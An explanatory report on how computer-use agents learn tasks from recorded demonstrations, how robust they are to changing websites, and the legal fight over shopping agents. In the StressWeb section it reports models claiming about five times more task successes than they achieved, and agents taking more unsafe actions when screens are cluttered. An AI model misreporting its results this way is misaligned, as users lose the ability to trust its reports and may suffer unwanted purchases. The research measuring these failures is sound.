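In the simplest case, a demonstration can help an agent do the same task that was demonstrated. *UI-Mate* tested UI-Mate-27B on 33 office tasks from OSWorkerBench, each spanning three to five applications. The agent attempted every task three times with a demonstration and three times without, with the same instructions, starting states and step limits. With demonstrations, strict success, which requires the final state to meet every condition, rose from 17 of 99 runs (17.2%) to 35 of 99 (35.4%). The average partial score rose from 67.9% to 81.1%.

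The agent also worked longer with a demonstration, taking 216 steps on average instead of 173. Without one, it often stopped after finishing only part of the work, especially in tasks that repeat the same steps for several items.

This is a large improvement, but the conditions were very favorable. The demonstrations came from a stronger agent's successful runs of the same 33 tasks. People then edited them, cutting unnecessary steps and completing any parts the agent had left unfinished. The test therefore shows how well UI-Mate-27B can follow a clean example of the same task, not whether a person's recording of one task helps with a different one.

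Two smaller tests gave more mixed results. On 30 OSWorld tasks that UI-Mate-27B had failed without help but a stronger agent could solve, the average score rose from 40.3% to 65.8%. Scores improved on 18 tasks and fell on four, which the team attributes to the agent misapplying the demonstration or following it when it conflicted with the current screen. The second test used human recordings and online tutorials to demonstrate ten very long tasks, most of them in the game-development program Godot. The average score rose only from 76.8% to 81.2%. Four tasks improved, three stayed the same and three got slightly worse.

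In one of the team's case studies, the agent had to read several PDFs and fill in a visa-related application that required proof of $18,000 in funding. Without a demonstration, it misread the documents, entered wrong values and attached a certificate for only $12,000, scoring 24.5%. The demonstration showed someone enlarging the PDF viewer, finding the important fields and cross-checking the values before submitting. With this guidance, the agent found the right certificate and scored 99.5%. This is a single, hand-picked case, but it shows that a demonstration can teach an agent how to check its work as well as where to click.

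*Work2Skill*, published in October 2026, tested demonstrations that people had recorded. The team collected 350 demonstrations, totaling about eight and a half hours, and kept only complete and successful recordings. Sixty-four of the tasks came from MyPCBench, a benchmark of personal and office tasks such as booking flights, and 286 came from OSWorld-Verified. Each of four models wrote skills from the recordings and then attempted the tasks with those skills in its prompt. The table gives average scores out of 100 without and with skills. The middle column covers altered versions of the MyPCBench tasks.

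| Model | MyPCBench, same tasks | MyPCBench, changed tasks | OSWorld-Verified subset, same tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 74.73 → 85.27 (+10.54) | 73.45 → 81.75 (+8.30) | 74.47 → 81.97 (+7.50) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.53 → 86.20 (+4.67) | 83.30 → 87.23 (+3.93) | 79.23 → 82.34 (+3.11) |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 38.38 → 44.56 (+6.18) | 42.94 → 51.58 (+8.64) | 32.52 → 36.36 (+3.84) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 24.27 → 34.11 (+9.84) | 27.80 → 36.25 (+8.45) | 27.48 → 33.41 (+5.93) |

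All four models improved on the original tasks, gaining 4.67 to 10.54 points on MyPCBench and 3.11 to 7.50 points on the OSWorld-Verified subset. The benefit is therefore unlikely to depend on the peculiarities of one model.

The average scores include partial credit, and full success was less common. With skills, GPT-5.5 fully completed 48.4% of the MyPCBench tasks, up from 23.4%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best result at 50.0%, but it still made mistakes or left steps out in half the tasks, even after seeing a correct recording of each one.

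### When the task changes

A user who records a purchase usually wants the agent to handle the next purchase too, even if the product model, quantity or price differs. The middle column of the table shows the closest test of this. *Work2Skill* rewrote each of the 64 MyPCBench tasks within the same application and had the models reuse the old skills unchanged. For example, one task changed from booking a Friday evening flight to New York's JFK airport with a seat on the left to booking a Tuesday morning flight to Philadelphia with a seat on the right.

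The skills remained useful on the changed tasks, where the average gain across the four models was 7.3 points, compared with 7.8 on the original ones. Some variants changed more than the values in a task. One original task was to select a user's three largest positions in a prediction market, and its variant was to select the two smallest. Another variant replaced preparing a tax return with reading one the user had already filed.

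This is fairly good evidence that a human recording can help with a related task. But the test used the same applications as the recordings, so the results apply better to a new order from the same shop than to an order from a shop the agent has no recording of.

Zhang and colleagues tested a different kind of change with ShowUI-Aloha. For each of 361 OSWorld tasks, a person demonstrated an altered version, and the agent then had one attempt at the original. One task was to copy every file whose name ended in "failed.ipynb" while preserving the folder structure. Its demonstration showed someone copying a single file from one folder to another. The agent completed 217 tasks (60.1%), including 42 of the 46 in Chrome but only 35 of the 93 that involved several applications.

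Zhang and colleagues repeated 30 of the tasks without demonstrations, and the number completed fell from 19 (63.3%) to 11 (36.7%). This is a large drop in a small sample, and the agent used GPT-4o, which is much weaker than current models and probably benefited more from being shown what to do. Zhang and colleagues also list lower scores for agents without demonstrations, but those agents used other models and were scored differently, so the gap is weak evidence of how much a demonstration helps.

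Adapting a demonstration to a different number of items seems to be harder than adapting it to different item names. The *UI-Mate* team collected 45 human recordings of tasks related to, but different from, its test tasks. It has no overall result for them yet. In a pilot on ten of the tasks, the recordings helped on balance after the team repeated the relevant part of the demonstration to match the number of items in the new task, but the results were still unstable. In the cartridge example, an order for three different cartridges would require doing the first two subtasks three times and the last two once. An agent that follows the recorded sequence too closely might place three separate orders instead.

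### What makes a skill useful

How a system writes up a recording can matter as much as the recording itself. *Work2Skill* compared its skills with plain lists of steps, made by taking only the action text from ShowUI-Aloha's output for the same recordings. On the OSWorld-Verified subset, all four models scored 0.3 to 2.7 points lower with these lists than with no guidance. The comparison left out the rest of ShowUI-Aloha, including its planner and its descriptions of what should happen after each action, so it isn't a fair measure of that system. It does suggest that a bare list of steps can make a capable model perform worse.

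A list of steps can leave out instructions that an agent needs. In one restaurant booking task, the user wanted a table for ten at a particular restaurant, but asked the agent to look up three alternatives and save the top two as favorites before confirming. With the list of steps, GPT-5.5 made the booking but didn't finish the work on the alternatives, and scored 55 out of 100. With the skill, it scored 100. The skill included instructions to handle the alternatives first, compare every row of the confirmation box with the request, and cancel if any row was wrong. It also included a warning that the search form might reset the date and party size. The same kind of check would be valuable on the review page for a printer cartridge.

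The quality of the recording also matters. When the agent that wrote the skills could watch the video but had no access to the still images linked to each action, GPT-5.5's score fell by 10.63 points to 74.64, about the same as with no skill. Removing the names of the clicked controls lowered the score by at least five points, as did removing the keyboard log and the markings on the images. All of these tests used the 64 MyPCBench tasks, where a single task counts for about 1.6 percentage points of the success rate, so small differences between results mean little.

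A weaker model writes less useful skills. GPT-5.5 gained 10.54 points from its own skills but only 1.08 from those that Qwen3.5-9B wrote from the same recordings. Qwen3.5-9B scored 34.11 with its own skills and 36.66 with GPT-5.5's, which is still less than half of GPT-5.5's score.

### Finding demonstrations online

A user doesn't always have to record the demonstration. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Online Videos at Inference Time for Computer-Use Agents*, built a system that looks for YouTube tutorials when it receives a task. Unlike the video projects described earlier, it uses the tutorials only to guide the current task, without any training.

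The system writes a search query, collects up to 50 videos and filters out those that don't show the right software. A vision-language model then labels the actions and cuts each video into short clips, each with a written objective, such as finding all occurrences of a value in a spreadsheet. Before every action, the agent checks whether its current clip still matches what is on the screen. If it doesn't, the agent shortlists clips by their objectives, looks at the actions in the most promising ones and picks one clip or none.

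The gains were modest. With GPT-5 mini as the model, success on OSWorld-Verified rose from 41.0% to 43.1%. The system had found suitable videos for only 211 of the 361 tasks, and success on those rose from 46.8% to 50.3%, or about seven more tasks. On WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites, success rose from 47.3% to 51.5%. There, the system used videos that other researchers had recorded to cover the benchmark's skills, which made relevant guidance much easier to find than on YouTube.

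The gain depended on selecting the right clip. When Liu and colleagues gave the agent a whole video, success on the 211 tasks was 45.8%, slightly worse than with no video. This fits the *UI-Mate* team's experience that a complete demonstration can confuse the model about where it is in the task. The gain also disappeared when the agent got the text of a clip without its screenshots. The skills in *Work2Skill*, however, are useful without images, perhaps because they state conditions and checks that a short list of actions omits and only the screenshots show.

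Public tutorials can explain how to use a spreadsheet or a common checkout page, but not which company portal an employee should use or which saved card belongs to the business. Someone has to record or write instructions for procedures that depend on such details.

### Record & Replay and Record a skill

OpenAI's product update log, *ChatGPT Business* (2026), lists Record & Replay under June 18, 2026, as a feature of the Codex app, the company's desktop software for running agents. Anthropic's version, "Record a skill", is part of Cowork, the section of the Claude app for longer tasks.

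According to OpenAI's product guide, *Record & Replay*, the user chooses "Record a skill", adds any helpful context, approves the recording, performs the task and then stops the recording. Codex inspects what it captured and drafts a skill that states when to use it, what inputs it needs, what steps to follow and how to check the outcome. OpenAI's *Introducing Record & Replay* calls this an "inspectable, editable skill", and the user can ask Codex to refine it.

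The guide recommends telling Codex before the recording what the goal is and which inputs may vary, and adding any hidden preferences to the skill afterwards. For the cartridge, the user could say that the model number will change and later add a line ruling out refilled cartridges.

To reuse the skill, the user starts a new conversation, asks Codex to use it and supplies the new values. Codex can operate the screen, use browser actions or call a connected plugin, depending on what is available, so Record & Replay doesn't simply repeat the recorded clicks. If the shop had a plugin, Codex might order the cartridge without opening the product page shown in the recording.

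Anthropic's feature works similarly but also records the user's voice, unless they mute the microphone. *How to create custom skills* recommends talking through the task, because narration can explain why the user skips a step or prefers one option over another. A recording can last about ten minutes. Claude then reviews it and shows a card with a proposed skill, which the user can save or dismiss. If the recording overlaps with an existing skill, Claude proposes changes to that skill instead. The user can expand the card to read the full text before deciding, but the guide doesn't require this. Someone who saves the cartridge skill unread might not notice that it fixes the delivery address or sets no price limit.

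Both companies warn users not to show passwords or other sensitive information while recording. Neither guide gives a success rate for the skills, so the best public evidence of how well this approach works comes from research systems such as *Work2Skill*, which may differ from the products in important ways.

Access was still limited in the summer of 2026. Both features required a Mac. Anthropic offered its version on the Pro, Max and Team plans, but not on the Free or Enterprise plans. OpenAI initially excluded the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. WinCentral's *OpenAI expands Codex Computer Use, Memories and Chrome Extension to Europe* reports that OpenAI has since brought Computer Use, which Record & Replay requires, to those regions, but it doesn't list Record & Replay itself. *Work2Skill* cites both companies' documentation for the features, which was still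 online on September 20, 2026.

The products also differ in what triggers a saved skill. In Tencent's UI-Mate app, the user attaches a saved workflow to a task, and in OpenAI's guide, the user asks for the skill. Anthropic says that Claude reads each skill's short description to decide when to use it, and that recorded skills work like any others. Letting Claude choose is convenient for a skill that formats a report, but riskier for one that ends with a purchase. If the description of the cartridge skill were just "handles printer ink", Claude might select it when the user only wanted to know the current price. A description that limits the skill to explicit requests to buy would make that mistake less likely.

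## How much does the model depend on the websites and apps it uses?

Even a well-written skill for buying printer cartridges depends on a website that neither the user nor the model's maker controls. The shop can move or rename a button, add a step to the checkout or block agents without warning the people whose agents shop there. The harm from a redesign depends partly on how the agent finds each control.

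### Four ways to find a button

A simple macro repeats the recorded click on "Add to cart" at position (1105, 640), so it works only while the window size, zoom level and page layout stay the same. If the click misses, the macro goes on to the next step without detecting the error.

A script can instead save a selector, an expression that picks out an element in the page source, such as "the button with the ID add-to-cart". This selector still works if the button moves or changes color, but it fails if developers rename the ID, even though the page looks the same to shoppers. A failed selector usually matches nothing, so the script can stop and report an error. But some selectors describe a position in the page's structure, such as "the third button in the second box", and these can match the wrong button if that structure changes.

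*AI Agent Systems* (2026) lists ordinary variations that can break brittle selectors, including translated pages, layouts that adapt to screen size, and A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions of a page to different users. A/B tests are especially awkward for demonstrations because the user may record one version of a checkout and the agent may get the other, even though the shop hasn't redesigned anything.

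With an accessibility tree, the agent can look for a button named "Add to cart", wherever it is on the page and whatever its ID. This fails if the button has no label, and the match is ambiguous if the same button appears under each of five recommended products. A script that needs the exact name also fails if the shop changes it to "Add to basket". A language model can work out that the two names mean the same thing, but a wrong guess can cost the user money. For example, it might click "Buy now", which on some sites places the order immediately.

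Finally, a model can recognize the button in a screenshot. Changes to the page source don't matter if the page looks the same, and the model can often cope with a new color or position. But it may click in the wrong place when the display looks unfamiliar. In examples from *AgentHijack* (2026), a benchmark that adds common disturbances to desktop tasks, the small model UI-TARS-1.5-7B missed its targets when the screen resolution changed or when extra marks or subtitles appeared.

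### Pop-ups, expired logins and CAPTCHAs

An agent that is good at finding buttons can still get stuck when something interrupts the task. A pop-up may cover the button the agent needs, or it may cause a mistake without covering anything. In another example from *AgentHijack*, the agent made an unnecessary click when a pop-up appeared, although the button it needed was in full view. When an app window minimized itself, the agent wrongly concluded that its own last action had closed it. *D-GARA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested Android agents with permission requests, battery warnings and update prompts, and found that performance dropped substantially.

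Expired logins are harder to handle because the agent may lack the information it needs. The user was already logged in when they recorded the cartridge purchase, so the recording contains no login page. If the shop has ended the session three months later, the agent has to ask the user to log in again or use a stored login.

A CAPTCHA is a test, often a picture puzzle, that a website uses to tell people from programs. A model with better vision or planning might be able to solve it, but it would still lack permission, because the site's owner put the test there to keep programs out.

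### How agents fare on altered pages

In *StressWeb*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of several kinds of website changes separately. They built ten websites with 149 tasks, such as filling in forms and making purchases, and made six altered versions of each site. Eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, attempted every task in every version. The models received screenshots and the page's HTML, and a program checked whether they reached each of several milestones in a task.

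| Version of the website | Average share of milestones reached |
|---|---|
| Original | 54.3% |
| Messier page source, with split-up text and hidden decoys | 49.8% |
| Clicks and text entries fail at random (35% chance) | 46.1% |
| Resized, rotated or shifted elements | 45.8% |
| Pop-ups | 43.0% |
| Some buttons need a double click, and the page says so | 31.3% |
| Some buttons need a double click, and the page doesn't say so | 26.2% |

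Computer science graduate students reached every milestone in all seven versions. They averaged 7.0 steps on the original sites and 7.7 when they had to discover the double click themselves. The altered tasks were therefore still easy for people, while the models often repeated a click that had no effect or gave up early. Few real shops would suddenly require a double click, so the last two rows are better evidence of how slowly the models adapted than of how a normal redesign would affect them. The row with shifted elements is probably closer to a normal redesign.

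The alterations also made the models worse at judging whether they had completed a task. In the worst case, the models reported 5.3 times as many successes as they had achieved. A user who gets a false report may not discover the failure until the cartridge doesn't arrive.

These models date from 2025, and even on the original sites they missed almost half the milestones. In *RealGUINoise*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used newer models and a wider range of disturbances. They ran seven agents on 172 web tasks and 35 phone tasks, with and without 42 kinds of interface noise, such as tiny close buttons, fake search bars and incoming calls. Six agents used GPT-5.5 and one used Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had three attempts at a task, with up to ten actions per attempt, and a task counted as completed if any attempt succeeded.

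All seven agents did worse with the noise. The best web agent, Self-Operating Computer, completed 85.6% of its tasks on clean pages and 71.4% on noisy ones. WebVoyager, a research agent from 2024, fell from 31.3% to 17.9%, the largest relative drop among the web agents. Both phone agents completed 40.0% of their tasks without noise, but with noise one completed 25.7% and the other 8.6%. The 8.6% is three tasks out of 35, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. Both phone agents used the same model, so the difference probably comes mainly from the software around it.

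A task counted as completed if at least one of three attempts succeeded. This scoring is generous for an agent that makes purchases, because a shopper can't place an order three times and keep the best attempt. Self-Operating Computer's score of 71.4% means that between 23.8% and 71.4% of its individual attempts succeeded.

Changes to appearance reduced task completion by 16.0%, less than unexpected responses to clicks (23.1%), misleading or contradictory content (26.7%), and delays and interruptions (35.3%). This broadly agrees with *StressWeb*, where visual changes did less harm than changes to what a click does. Wu and colleagues also found that agents that click on screen coordinates coped relatively well with visual noise, while several that choose elements from the page's structure did worse. They treat this result as exploratory because the agents differ in many other ways, but it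 gives reason to doubt that access to the page's structure alone makes an agent robust.

The noise also led to more harmful actions. The researchers listed unsafe actions and consequences for each task and measured how often the agents avoided them. For Claude's computer-use agent, that rate fell from 98.6% on clean screens to 78.6% with noise. The two phone agents fell from 100% to 80.0% and 54.3%. On an altered checkout page, an agent may fail to buy the cartridge, and it may also click something the user didn't want.

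### The rabbit r1 and the charge of scripted automation

The start-up rabbit ran into the problem of changing websites with the r1, a device it had already sold to the public. The company had announced that the r1's model learned by demonstration and could cope with a changed interface. But the device worked with only four services at launch, including Uber, Spotify and DoorDash, according to Lazzaro's (2024) *Fortune* article, *The Rabbit R1 is an example*. Reviews were harsh, and Engadget's Devindra Hardawar called the r1 "a toy that fails at almost everything".

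The first LAM worked through Playwright, an open-source tool that lets a program open web pages, click and type. Developers mostly use it to test websites. Users logged in to a service through a browser on rabbit's servers, and rabbit's software then used Playwright to operate the site for them.

Critics said that programmers had scripted the steps for each service in advance, and that rabbit was presenting this automation as a model that had learned from people. In a published reply, rabbit described Playwright as a tool through which a model like LAM can control web apps, and said that most companies with similar products, such as Adept, use Playwright or something like it. It also explained that critics would find little of its technology in the browser environments that users could reach because, for security, it kept the LAM on separate servers that sent commands to those environments.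 By the time of the reply, the system had handled more than 40,000 requests.

The use of Playwright doesn't settle the dispute, since Bai and colleagues also used it to carry out the models' actions in *StressWeb*. The deciding question is whether a trained model chose each command or a programmer fixed it beforehand. According to the reply, neural systems are general but slow and unstable, while symbolic systems are rigid but stable and efficient. The reply adds that a state machine, a fixed map of screens and the possible moves between them, can drive most functions of most consumer apps.

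That description is closer to the critics' allegations than to the launch announcement. The reply includes no test in which the LAM learned a task from a recording or handled a redesigned page. The charge is therefore plausible, at least for much of the first product, but rabbit's description is too general to show how much of the system was scripted.

rabbit later gave its own account of what had gone wrong. In rabbit's *LAM playground*, the company said it had discovered "a number of technical limitations" that affected both the user experience and the number of services it could support. Any design that needs separate work for each service has this difficulty. Each new service adds another interface to maintain, and a redesign can break an integration that worked the day before.

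### From LAM playground to DLAM

On October 1, 2024, rabbit released LAM playground, a web agent that needed only an instruction and could attempt a task on any website. rabbit based it on WebVoyager, with modifications. The agent combined a screenshot with the page source to find controls. It still acted through Playwright or a similar tool, but a general model now chose the commands based on the live page.

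The company acknowledged that people remember the layout of sites they visit often, while a language model has to work through each site as if for the first time. It starts with a rough plan and revises it as each page loads, and it can take wrong steps. It may also have struggled considerably with altered pages, given how much WebVoyager's score fell in tests by Wu and colleagues, although those tests used a different model and not rabbit's modified version of WebVoyager.

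A demonstration can supply this kind of knowledge about a site. On November 21, 2024, rabbit brought recording back with a beta version of teach mode. The user opened a website in a browser on rabbit's servers, logged in if necessary, named the lesson and performed the task. According to Engadget's *Teach mode, Rabbit's tool for automating R1 tasks*, the software translated each click into an instruction that the r1 could carry out later. Users could annotate the steps and test the lesson before using it. In *Teach mode is here* (2024), rabbit wrote that the agent could also swap certain details to perform similar tasks. Twenty testers had created more than 400 lessons, but the company still called the feature experimental and said its output was sometimes unpredictable.

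For Notebookcheck's *Rabbit R1 teach mode hands-on*, Stephen Pereyra taught an r1 to fetch the latest review from the publication's own website. Without needing to log in, he ticked a box to show only reviews, opened the newest one and selected the text to read aloud. The r1 completed the task in three of six attempts, but it took about four to five minutes to begin reading and read out its own summary instead of the selected text. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 88%, and the review doesn't identify the cause of the failures. Still, this task was much easier than making a purchase.

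Rabbit warned users of its teach mode that the agent could have trouble with certain HTML elements. It also warned that sites might wrongly flag the agent as a malicious bot and respond with CAPTCHAs, blocked logins or alert emails. Users also had to log in again whenever a site ended their session.

The company's later products moved away from recordings. It released an Android agent in 2025 and, in early 2026, DLAM, which operates a Windows or Mac computer. The user connects the r1 to the computer by USB, shares the screen through a web page and then types or speaks a request, according to rabbit's *first major update of 2026* (2026). The company says DLAM makes mistakes and is "not fast enough yet". OS3 followed later in 2026. According to rabbit's *building in public*, it takes a desired outcome and "works out the rest", using models the user chooses. That page's timeline lists no teach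 mode milestone after 2024.

This history suggests that a company selling to the public gained more from a general model that could attempt any site than from procedures for particular sites. However, *Work2Skill* found that demonstrations still help models much stronger than those rabbit had in 2024.

### Websites that block agents

One of rabbit's example requests for DLAM is to add a 12-pack of Diet Coke to an Amazon cart. Whether an agent may do this is now a legal question, because Amazon doesn't want outside agents in its store.

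Amazon's terms prohibit "any use of data mining, robots, or similar data gathering and extraction tools", according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon blocks Perplexity from sending its AI agents to purchase goods* (2025). Amazon has also published rules against specific agents. In November 2025, Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025) described a new rule against "ChatGPT-User", which ChatGPT uses to fetch live information from websites. Such a rule works only if the agent identifies itself accurately. A browser normally sends each site a user-agent string, a line of text that identifies the software, but a developer can make an agent send the same string as an ordinary browser.

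A website can easily block an agent that identifies itself. If the agent doesn't identify itself, it may get through, but the site's owner can accuse its developer of concealment.

On September 20, 2026, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent, after Meta declined a request to remove Amazon from the service. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, reported that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency. Users who sent Muse to shop there saw a message that an "unauthorized AI agent" was violating the Conditions of Use that Amazon's customers had agreed to. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported that Amazon also planned to block agents from Google and OpenAI.

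*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's complaints that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing, appears to capture and store customers' login details, and bypasses the personalization on Amazon's shopping pages. Meta had already said that Muse can't see users' passwords or payment methods. Amazon also compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision about whether to take part.

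rabbit made the opposite case when Engadget asked about blocking in 2024. Its users log in to their own accounts and pay the companies directly, it said, so the agent is just another way of using a service, much like playing music on a phone instead of a laptop. It expected CAPTCHAs and similar systems to evolve to distinguish "good agents" from malicious bots.

A shop has good reason to want to know when software is using a customer's account, especially if the software's maker stores the login. But Amazon also has a commercial interest in keeping shoppers on its own pages, where it decides which products they see, and its complaint about personalization has more to do with that interest than with security.

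### Amazon v. Perplexity

The main legal test so far involves Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity with a built-in assistant that can shop for the user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products could not use the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). On October 31, 2025, Amazon accused Perplexity of using agents to "covertly intrude" into the store (*Demand to Cease and Desist*, 2025), and it sued in November.

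Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorized access to computers, and a similar California law. On March 9, 2026, a district court granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have kept Perplexity's agents out while the case continued. The court sided with Amazon on what Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) describes as a central question, whether the agents needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's.

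On August 4, 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, vacated the injunction. It was the first federal appeals court to apply the CFAA to AI agents, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The judges first asked whether Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers at all, before asking whether it had permission to do so.

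Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that their answer depended on how Comet works. The assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. The user's computer then communicates with Amazon. The court concluded that the user had accessed Amazon's computers with the help of a tool, so Amazon was unlikely to win its claim against Perplexity under either law. It also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak, including the argument that the assistant might not choose the best price or product. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

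The ruling concerned only a preliminary injunction, so the court assessed Amazon's chances of success and didn't decide the whole case. It left open contract claims, including breach of a site's terms. The court also said that the result might differ for a more autonomous agent, or for one whose maker's servers communicate directly with the website.

That last limit makes the location of the browser legally important, even though a user would see little difference. DLAM operates the user's own computer, which is similar to the arrangement the court considered. Teach mode also used the r1's network connection, but its browser ran in rabbit's cloud, so the same reasoning might not protect it.

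Amazon then asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but the court left its ruling in place on September 10, 2026, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted, according to Constantin. A dispute about the technical facts could matter a great deal because the August ruling rested on them.

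Amazon wouldn't have to allow agents on its site even if Perplexity ultimately won on the hacking claims. It blocked Muse after the August ruling and didn't need an injunction to do so. Showing an agent how to buy something on Amazon doesn't help the user if the agent can't open the store.

### APIs and agent-facing checkout

A shop that wants orders from agents can offer them an API or a checkout designed for software. The agent sends a product number, a quantity and an address, and gets back a price and an order number in a fixed format, so pop-ups and moved buttons don't affect it. The shop can reject an incomplete order with a clear error message. It can also give each agent its own credentials, so the agent doesn't have to pretend to be a person. Payment protocols can add proof of what the user authorized.

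A model that uses a shop's API still depends on the shop. The shop decides which functions to offer, and it might let agents place orders but not return goods. It can also change the API or withdraw access. But it usually publishes the API's format and can announce changes in advance, while few companies give notice before moving a button.

The main drawback of bypassing the screen is limited coverage. Song and colleagues point out that much everyday software can be reached only through its graphical interface. This applies to many small shops, government forms and internal company systems. Amazon could build a checkout for agents but admit only the ones it chose. An agent that works through screens can at least attempt tasks where it has no other access.

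An agent that works with more shops can complete more of a user's orders, even if it fails more often at each shop. Suppose a user orders equally often from 20 shops. An agent that can use only the five with a suitable API, and completes 98% of its orders there, handles 24.5% of the user's orders (0.98 × 5/20). An agent that works through the screen at 18 of the shops and completes 80% of its orders there handles 72%. However, most of the first agent's failures are orders it can't start, which take a little of the user's time, while the second agent's failures may include wrong or duplicate orders.

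Website owners can also make their existing pages easier for agents to use. *Designing Agent-Ready Websites for AI Web Agents* (2026) attributes many failures to pages designed for people to look at, which give agents incomplete or inconsistent information. It also describes agents that choose the right action but apply it to the wrong control because the interface is ambiguous. Clear, unique labels would help with both problems and would also help people who use screen readers. Improving existing pages costs less than building a separate checkout and keeps the whole site available, but it only helps if the owner is willing to let agents in.

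Developers can combine both routes. OpenAI's Codex, for example, can use a plugin where one is available and the screen where it isn't. For purchases, such a system needs the same limits on both routes. If an API rejects the cartridge order because the price has risen above $45, the agent shouldn't open the website and buy the cartridge there.

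## What does a demonstration fail to tell the model?

The $45 limit on the cartridge order came from the user's new request. The recording shows only a purchase at $40, which fits a limit of $45, a limit of $200 or no limit. When the skill is used later, the price, the stock or the account may be different, and the model has to guess what the user would want.

### One recording, many rules

Suppose the user now asks for "another black K210" without giving a price limit. Each row of the table describes one thing that could have changed since the recording.

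| What has changed | Behaviors that fit the recording | What this user wants |
|---|---|---|
| The cartridge costs $140 | Buy it anyway; look for another seller; stop and report the price | Stop and report the price |
| The K210 is sold out, and the shop offers a refilled one | Buy the refilled one; look for another seller; stop and report | Stop and report, because a refilled cartridge once leaked |
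| A box for monthly deliveries is already ticked | Leave it ticked; clear it; ask | Clear it and buy one cartridge |
| The account has a new default address | Use the new address; switch back to the old one; ask | Use the new address, because the office has moved |

With three possible behaviors for each of four changes, there are 3^4 = 81 rules that would reproduce the recorded purchase exactly. The recording contains none of the four changes, so a policy could follow any of these rules and get the same behavior-cloning loss on it.

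General knowledge makes some of these rules much more likely than others. Few shoppers want a subscription they didn't choose, so a capable model will probably clear the box. The address is harder because the new one is right if the office has moved, but the old one is right if a colleague used the account to send a gift. Neither the recording nor the checkout page shows which happened.

General knowledge helps much less when a preference is arbitrary. *ICLWorld* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) gives each task three versions with the same goal and starting situation but different rules, such as which letter case to use in a notification. In the videos, a person applies the rule without stating it. Three models that received no rule at all completed between 2.7% and 8.1% of 37 computer tasks. With videos, GPT-6 Astra completed 75.7% of the tasks under one set of rules and 48.6% under each of the other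 two, but only 37.8% under all three. The rules were often deliberately counterintuitive, so guessing should work better in ordinary shopping. Still, an agent that gets one purchase right may have followed its own habits, which happened to match the user's.

### What the recording leaves out

The model that drafts a skill has to distinguish fixed values from those that vary. A sample skill for booking a restaurant in *Work2Skill* gets this partly right. Its inputs include the restaurant, date, party size and area to search for alternatives. However, several later steps still call for "Scranton-area" restaurants because the original task requested them. An agent booking a table in Boston would have to ignore this leftover detail.

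A demonstration also leaves out the reasons for the user's choices. The recording would look the same whether the user picked the saved card because it belongs to the business or because the shop listed it first. Liu and colleagues found that when a rule like this determined which items to select, which labels to apply or which procedure to follow, success rates were 4.5 to 9.6 percentage points higher with a written rule than with a video. When the final result made the rule visible, as with a text format, videos and written rules worked equally well.

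A recording of a successful purchase can't show what would have made the user abandon it, or what to do if the shop rejects the card or runs out of stock. Under the restaurant skill, if the requested time is unavailable, the agent must not confirm another one unless the task allows alternatives. This caution would also rule out the refilled cartridge. But the skill also has the agent keep the site's default time if the user hasn't given one, which is sensible for a reservation. At a checkout, keeping the default would leave the monthly-delivery box ticked.

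Finally, a demonstration doesn't show which clicks were accidental. Suppose the user opened the seller's profile before adding the cartridge to the cart. This may have been an accident, or a check the user makes before every purchase. The drafting model in *Work2Skill* has to leave out accidental clicks. If it keeps one, the agent may repeat it in every later order. If it mistakes the check for an accident, the skill will omit the check.

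### A tax return that stops before submission

A form can be complete without being ready to submit. One task in *Work2Skill* uses SpeedTax, a simulated tax website. The user has started this year's return and asks the agent to take it to the review step, but adds, "Don't submit it yet". A correct recording therefore ends before submission.

Without the written instruction, that ending is ambiguous. The user may want to check the figures, may be waiting for a document, or may have stopped recording too early. Suppose they ask the agent to "do my tax return" next year. If they always check the figures, they want the agent to stop at the review step again, but if they ended the recording early, they may expect it to submit. Stopping is the safer guess, because the user can submit a finished return in a moment, while correcting a filed one can take weeks.

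In *Work2Skill*, the drafting model always received the task instruction along with the recording, even in tests that removed the images or the keyboard log. The method may therefore work somewhat less well than reported for users who record a task without explaining it.

In the altered version of the task, the agent only has to read a filed return, but it still receives the old skill, which was written for moving an unfinished return forward. The procedure therefore fits the goal even less. The skill may help the agent navigate the site, but any change the agent makes to the return would be a mistake.

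### Showing how and giving permission

A user who buys a cartridge while recording shows the agent how to buy one but doesn't clearly authorize it to buy more. According to the drafting instructions in *Work2Skill*, a recorded change "does not authorize an extra persistent mutation", meaning a lasting change that the task doesn't require. The prompt for the agent that later uses the skill describes the skill as advice and gives priority to the user's current instruction.

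Product documentation can be less clear. OpenAI's *Record & Replay* guide suggests recording how to file an expense or book a parking space, both of which end in a consequential action. The guide explains how to approve the recording but has no rule on whether a saved skill authorizes later bookings, although each run begins with a new request from the user.

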